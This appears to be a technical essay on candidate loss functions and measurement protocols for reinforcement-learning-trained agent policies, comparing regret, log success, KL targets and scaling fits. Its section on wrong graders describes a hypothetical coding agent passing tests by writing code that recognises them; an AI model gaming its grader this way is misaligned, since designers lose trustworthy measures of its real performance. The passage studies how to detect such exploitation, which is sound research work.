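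Loss on fixed text can also rise because a model's style has changed. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolates between adapters trained on fixed data and measures the loss on the correct final answer, placed immediately after the question. On a path ending at a DPO model, the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64, which the paper describes as a barrier. But the DPO model's correct solutions to competition problems had a median length of 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for a supervised model. A model that usually reasons at length will assign a low probability to an immediate answer, even one it would eventually reach. The paper acknowledges this but still concludes that interpolation destroys the solution. Scoring newly generated responses would be a better test.

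### Averaging trained models

Wu and colleagues averaged pairs of separately trained models and measured the accuracy of new responses. The 7-billion-parameter models all came from the same starting model, which scored 71.5% on MATH:

| Training | First model | Second model | Average of their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.5% | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| RLVR | 72.5% | 77.6% | 63.3% |
| RLVR | 80.1% | 77.6% | 60.8% |
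| Supervised | 71.5% | 45.5% | 71.9% |

All three RLVR averages did worse than the starting model, so a shared starting point did not prevent a barrier. Supervised averaging mostly undid the harm in the weaker model, and only brought accuracy back to about its original level. But on GSM8K, an easier mathematics benchmark, the supervised average scored 94.2%, higher than both individual models (86.8% and 86.2%).

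Wu and colleagues attribute the RLVR failures to nearly perpendicular updates that interfere with each other. In the first pair, training visibly changed 11.5% of the weights in both models, and about half of these moved in opposite directions, as expected by chance. But in a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on mathematics and the other on code, only about 10% of the shared weights moved in opposite directions. Averaging the two models still gave only 15.2% accuracy on a coding test, compared with 36.6% for the code model alone, so opposing weight changes can't fully explain the failures.

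They also report that the RLVR models lie in a sharper landscape, but the height of that landscape is the density of the networks' internal activations after projection onto two dimensions, so its sharpness does not measure the curvature of the loss or the expected return.

The accuracy scores may also reflect formatting problems. The code model scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to extract its answers. Checking the averaged models' responses by hand would show how much of the drop comes from worse reasoning.

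## What could serve as the loss of an agentic policy

Weights alone can't show whether a policy has improved, so most diagnostics also need a score. In pretraining, a single number fills that role. Training minimizes it, researchers compare models by it, and curvature tools differentiate it. No known quantity does all of this for an agent that acts over many steps. An ideal candidate would pass six tests:

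- We can evaluate it at any weights, including perturbed ones.
- Its values at different checkpoints are on the same scale.
- We know its lowest possible value.
- We can afford to estimate it.
- It responds to improvement while success is still rare.
- It tracks what the designers want, even where the reward function is wrong.

Pretraining loss doesn't pass all six either. Nobody knows the entropy of text, which is the lowest value the loss can reach, and predicting text well is only a means to building a useful model.

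### Expected return and regret

The obvious candidate is the expected return J(w), or the regret G(w) if we want a quantity to minimize. On a fixed set of tasks, both are defined for any weights w, and the return is often easy to interpret, for example as the share of tasks the agent completes.

Elliott and colleagues measure regret from R_max, the highest expected return that any setting of the network's weights can approach. They could calculate it for the cheese grid, but nobody can do so for an agent that browses the web. Often this doesn't matter, because R_max is a constant and drops out of gradients, curvature, the LLC estimate and differences between checkpoints. But we need R_max to know how close a policy is to the best possible one. For example, if broken websites make 10% of the tasks impossible, the maximum success rate is 90%. Raising the agent's success rate from 80% to 85%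 then halves the regret, from 0.10 to 0.05. If we wrongly assumed a maximum of 100%, we would calculate a fall of only a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15.

Regret also hardly changes while success is rare, which is a common situation in long episodes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right with the same probability, and any mistake ends the attempt:

| Reliability per step | Success rate | Regret | Negative log success |
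|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.994 | 5.13 |
| 97% | 4.8% | 0.952 | 3.05 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.634 | 1.01 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.095 | 0.10 |

Raising the reliability from 95% to 97% lowers the regret by 0.04, while raising it from 97% to 99% lowers it by 0.32. A sudden fall in regret is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the policy. The last column falls by about 2 in both cases, because the logarithm turns a product of 100 probabilities into a sum.

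### Negative log success probability

With a right-or-wrong reward, a policy has some probability p(x) of solving each task x. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats p(x) as the likelihood of a correct outcome. The counterpart of the pretraining loss is then

E[−log p(x)], averaged over tasks.

The logarithm also equals a series, −log p = Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, where (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k independent attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the regret, and adding terms brings the loss closer to the full logarithm:

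| Success rate | Regret | First 16 terms | Negative log success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For a policy that always fails, the full logarithm is infinite, but the 16-term version is 3.38. We can also estimate the 16-term version without bias from 16 or more attempts per task. Taking the logarithm of a measured success rate doesn't work if that rate is zero.

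To train on this objective, the paper sums the log-probability gradients of the successful responses and divides by the number of successes instead of the number of responses. With N responses per prompt, the average update follows the gradient of the series cut off after N terms. Sampling more responses therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise. Under the full logarithm, a small gain at a success rate of 1% counts 100 times as much as it does in the expected return. With 16 terms, it counts about 15 times as much. On mathematics problems, the method was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO at using extra attempts to find a correct answer.

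On a single task, taking the logarithm doesn't make rare successes easier to detect. If the success rate rises from 1% to 2% and we measure each rate with 1,000 attempts, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors whether we compare regrets or logarithms. As *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the success rate fully determines the distribution of a right-or-wrong reward, so transforming the rewards can't add information.

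The logarithm changes how much each task counts. Suppose a specialist policy solves one task 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, while a generalist solves both 45% of the time. The specialist has lower regret (0.50 versus 0.55), but the generalist has lower average negative log success (0.80 versus 2.31), so designers have to decide which policy they prefer.

This loss handles tasks with several valid solutions well, because p(x) sums the probabilities of all of them. When a tool behaves randomly, we have to average over its randomness before taking the logarithm. For example, if a website is down on 10% of visits, the best possible success rate is 90% and the lowest possible loss is 0.105. If we instead treated each random seed as a separate task, 10% of the tasks would be impossible and every policy would have an infinite loss.

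### KL divergence to a reward-tilted policy

RLHF often maximizes E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the reference policy and β is now the strength of the penalty instead of an inverse temperature. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give the standard solution for a single response y:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This target is the reference policy tilted towards high rewards. In 2022, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpreted KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior that training tries to approximate.

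Rearranging the definition gives

KL(π‖π*) = log Z − (E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref))/β.

The divergence from the target is therefore the regret of the penalized objective divided by β. If the model can represent π*, the minimum divergence is zero. We don't need Z to compare two checkpoints, since log Z is the same for both.

Suppose the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time, success earns 1, failure earns 0 and β is 0.5. The target then succeeds 65% of the time. If training changes only the success rate, leaving the mix of responses within successes and within failures unchanged, we get:

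| Success rate | KL from reference | Penalized objective | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 65% | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 99% | 1.54 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

The policy that succeeds 99% of the time has almost the same loss as the untrained one. Scoring them almost equally is right if the designers want the policy to stay close to the reference for its own sake, for example to preserve its style, but wrong if they added the penalty only to stabilize training. If they used no penalty, as in many reasoning set-ups, there is no natural value of β and so no natural target.

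The loss also depends on how the policy succeeds. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's successes use one method and 10% use another. A policy that always succeeds with the rarer method has an extra loss of log 10, or 2.3, even if both methods are equally good. In long episodes, harmless changes in wording can have an even larger effect. An average divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 20 over 20,000 tokens, which is much larger than any number in the table.

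Random environments raise the minimum KL above zero. Suppose an agent can use a reliable service that earns 0.6 or a flaky one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each equally often, and β is 0.1. The best penalized policy chooses the reliable service 73% of the time. But if we form the target by reweighting whole trajectories by exp(r/β), more than 96% of its probability goes to runs in which the flaky service worked. The agent can't make the service work more often, so the lowest KL to this target that any policy can reach is 3.03. Minimizing the KL still gives the right policy, but we can no longer tell from its value how close a policy is to the optimum.

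### Fixed preference pairs

The formula for π* also assumes that the policy class is tabular, meaning it can represent any assignment of probabilities to responses. Language models can't do this, so the lowest possible KL may be above zero even in an environment without randomness. Gopalan and colleagues study the consequences for DPO. DPO's loss is a log-likelihood on fixed preference pairs, so it can meet all four requirements in the first section, including a reusable sample.

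Minimizing this loss can still lower the reward. In one of their examples, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a single weight θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Suppose nearly all the preference pairs compare the first response with the third. With β = 2, minimizing the loss moves θ to about 0.5. This makes the first response more likely than the third, as in the data, but it also makes the second response, which has the highest reward, less likely. The expected reward falls from 1 to 0.88.

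### Log-loss on successful trajectories

Another way to get a fixed sample is to save a set of successful trajectories and measure how well each checkpoint predicts the actions in them:

L_S(w) = −average over saved trajectories of Σ log π_w(action | history so far).

The sum leaves out text from tools and websites, which the policy did not generate. Evaluating this loss requires no rollouts, so it takes about as much compute as evaluating pretraining loss.

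The loss on saved solutions also responds to training long before success is common. Suppose a saved solution has 100 actions, and training raises the probability of each from 80% to 85%. The chance of reproducing the whole solution rises from about 2 in 10 billion to about 9 in 100 million. We would never detect this change from rollouts, but the loss per action falls from 0.22 to 0.16, which is easy to measure.

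However, when tasks have several valid solutions, the loss can rise as the policy improves. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. The example solution for each training problem worked either forwards from the start or backwards from the result, with the direction chosen at random. The model solved about 80% of the test problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then raised accuracy to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which method suited each type of problem.

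Suppose we had scored that model on a fixed set of correct solutions, half of them worked forwards and half backwards for each type of problem. At first the model picks each method half the time, so the choice of method contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. If the trained model picks the better method 99% of the time, that contribution more than triples, to 2.31, because the model gives only a 1% probability to the method used in half of the solutions.

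Luck can also distort the sample. In the example with two services, if we save only trajectories that earned 1, every one of them uses the flaky service. A model that fits them perfectly would always choose that service and earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. Since every saved history leads to success, the loss also reveals little about whether the agent can recover from its own mistakes.

### Value-prediction error

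PPO's value network has its own loss, the average squared difference between predicted and actual returns. As with critic-loss plots, a low loss can accompany a bad policy. If the network predicts the exact success rate p for each task but can't predict individual outcomes, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at a success rate of 1%, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. If a policy improved steadily from 1% to 99%, this loss would rise and then fall.

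### Intrinsic performance and scaling curves

Expected return often changes unevenly with model size and training time, whereas pretraining loss tends to follow a smooth curve. In 2023, Hilton, Tang and Schulman proposed measuring intrinsic performance, the minimum compute needed to reach a given return across a family of models of different sizes. This measure ranks policies in the same order as return does, but its units are compute. In several game environments, they found that it followed power laws in model size and the amount of environment interaction.

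Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead fit a curve directly to the success rate R on held-out prompts:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the training compute, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and B controls the steepness. Every 100 steps, the model generated 16 responses to each of 1,000 held-out mathematics prompts. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500, closely predicted the next 50,000. Expected return on a fixed set of prompts can therefore be as predictable as a loss, at least for a stable training method.

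For one model and training method, we can turn this curve round to get a rough version of intrinsic performance:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B).

Suppose A is 0.61, R₀ is 0.21, B is 1 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. A success rate of 51% then corresponds to 6,000 GPU-hours and 60% to 78,000. Near the 61% ceiling, a small error in the measured success rate greatly changes the compute figure. If the measured 60% is really 59.5%, the figure is 51,000 GPU-hours, and if it is really 60.5%, the figure is 158,000. Above 61%, intrinsic performance is undefined. Intrinsic performance is also a property of a whole set of training runs, so it is a poor basis for studying small changes to one policy's weights.

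The fitted ceiling A can't serve as the missing R_max in the regret because it depends on the training method. When Khatri and colleagues increased the numerical precision of the network's final layer, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61, so 0.52 can't have been the best return the model could reach.

The fit may not even establish that there is a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a curve with a ceiling and a straight line in the logarithm of compute both fit the observed range well. In the example above, the success rate rises from 34% to 48% between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, and a straight line through those two points also matches the curve at the midpoint. The predictions are still close at 8,000 GPU-hours, 53% for the curve and 54% for the line, but at 64,000 they are 60% and 74%.

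### What fixed-text loss still offers

A policy trained by reinforcement learning is still a language model, so we can measure its prediction loss on ordinary text. Interest in this loss grew in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models (models before reinforcement learning) on held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards.

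Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that next-token prediction loss does not measure success at tasks, though it has tracked perceived performance surprisingly well. It misses much of what happens after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models.

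*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) fits a regression to 19 open-weight reasoning models, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's loss. For a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress was therefore associated with something other than base-model loss, although the data can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other post-training improvements.

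In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, Kaplan also writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while hardly changing the loss. If so, a diagnostic based on this loss could miss most of what reinforcement learning adds.

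Part of the gap arises because an agent's own actions lead it into situations that rarely appear in ordinary text. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of producing an unusual error page, about 39% of episodes will reach one. An agent that succeeds in all the other episodes has an overall success rate of 96% if it recovers from an error page nine times in ten, but 64% if it recovers one time in ten. A text sample without such pages can't distinguish these two policies.

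The return measures what the agent can do, but fixed-text loss is still worth measuring on a fine-tuned policy as a check for side effects. Small differences in this loss are easy to detect because the models are compared on the same tokens. A large rise can indicate that training has damaged the model's general knowledge, though a change of style can also raise it.

### When the grader is wrong

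All the measures based on reward fall when the policy learns to exploit the grader, even if it gets worse at the intended task. Suppose a coding agent solves 60% of its tasks honestly. After more training, it solves 50% honestly and passes another 40% by writing code that recognizes the tests. The measured regret falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but the regret on the intended task rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Negative log success also falls, from 0.51 to 0.11, when it should rise to 0.69.

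A KL penalty helps in some cases. Suppose the reference policy solves a task honestly 20% of the time and exploits the grader 0.1% of the time. If both earn the same reward, tilting multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so honest solutions remain 200 times as common in the target. Expected return alone would be the same for any mixture of the two. But if the exploit earns 1.5 and an honest solution earns 1, the result depends on the penalty coefficient β. With β = 0.5, honest solutions are still about 74 times as common as exploits. With β = 0.05, exploits are about 110 times as common as honest solutions.

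No mathematical transformation of a flawed reward can recover what the designers meant to reward. Detecting the flaw takes information that the reward doesn't contain, such as scores from a different grader or the results of human inspection.

### Matching losses to diagnostics

The table shows which diagnostics each candidate can support. Entries marked "inferred" follow from the definitions, but no published experiment appears to have tested them on a language-model policy.

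| Candidate | Curvature | LLC | Influence and susceptibilities | Plots and interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return or regret | Possible, with very many rollouts | Tested in a small grid | Tested in a small grid | Yes, with fresh rollouts |
| Negative log success | Inferred: possible, but noisy when success is rare | Inferred: same as regret at a perfect policy | Inferred: possible, with more weight on hard tasks | Yes, if truncated |
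| KL to tilted policy | Inferred: equals Fisher information at the target | Inferred: well defined at the target | Inferred: reward changes move the target | Yes, for a stated β |
| Log-loss on successful trajectories | Standard tools apply | Only near a minimum of this loss | Standard tools apply, with the usual approximations | Yes |
| Value-prediction error | Describes the value network | Describes the value network | Describes the value network | Describes the value network |
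| Intrinsic performance | No | No | No | Only as a rescaled axis |
| Fixed-text loss | Standard tools apply | Only near a minimum of this loss | Standard tools apply, with the usual approximations | Yes |

The LLC entry for negative log success follows because −log p always lies between 1 − p and (1 − p)/p. These bounds are nearly equal when p is close to 1, so the volume of good weights shrinks at the same rate for negative log success as for regret. The curvature of the two losses can differ when p is further from 1. In the one-action example, regret curves upwards at a success rate of 80% and downwards at 20%, whereas negative log success has a second derivative of 0.16 at both.

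Unlike expected return, the KL loss has a Hessian equal to the Fisher information when the policy matches the tilted target exactly, and the Fisher information is much easier to estimate. In their work on susceptibilities, Elliott and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has no "true" data distribution to perturb, so they perturb the task instead. For single-response RLHF, the tilted policy could serve as that distribution, and a change in reward would shift it by a known formula. Both ideas require the model to come close to the target, and nobody has shown that ordinary RLHF training gets close enough.

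### A measurement protocol

For an agent, the most defensible main score is the expected return on a frozen set of held-out tasks. This is a judgement based on the six tests and not an established standard. The other losses can then explain changes in that score. A careful measurement would work as follows:

1. **Freeze the task.** Save the prompts, tool versions, copies of websites (live ones can change between checkpoints), graders, time limits and sampling settings, and keep the tasks out of training.
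2. **Share random seeds.** Give the policies being compared the same tasks, the same environment seeds and the same random numbers for choosing tokens. With 1,000 episodes each and success rates near one half, independent measurements give a difference with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If shared seeds make the outcomes correlate at 0.8, it falls to 1.0.
3. **Use fresh rollouts for large perturbations.** Reweight old rollouts only while the importance weights stay nearly equal.
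4. **Calculate error bars over tasks.** Five attempts at one task are not five independent tests of the agent. With 200 tasks, five attempts each and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the standard error is 2.7 points, instead of the 1.6 that 1,000 independent episodes would give.
5. **Withhold a second grader from training.** Score the same episodes with both graders, and have people inspect a sample where they disagree. If only the training grader's score rises, the policy may be exploiting it.

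Measuring return with shared seeds can be misleading if the perturbation is too small. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no tokens, so the measured return looks perfectly flat. With a larger change, the responses soon diverge. If each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, only 14% of 2,000-token responses stay identical. The useful range lies in between, and we can find it by repeating the measurement at several perturbation sizes.

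Using the same scores to choose a checkpoint and to report its performance creates another bias. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.6 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. We should therefore evaluate the chosen checkpoint again with new seeds. We should not choose checkpoints by the second grader's score, because that would favour policies that exploit its mistakes.
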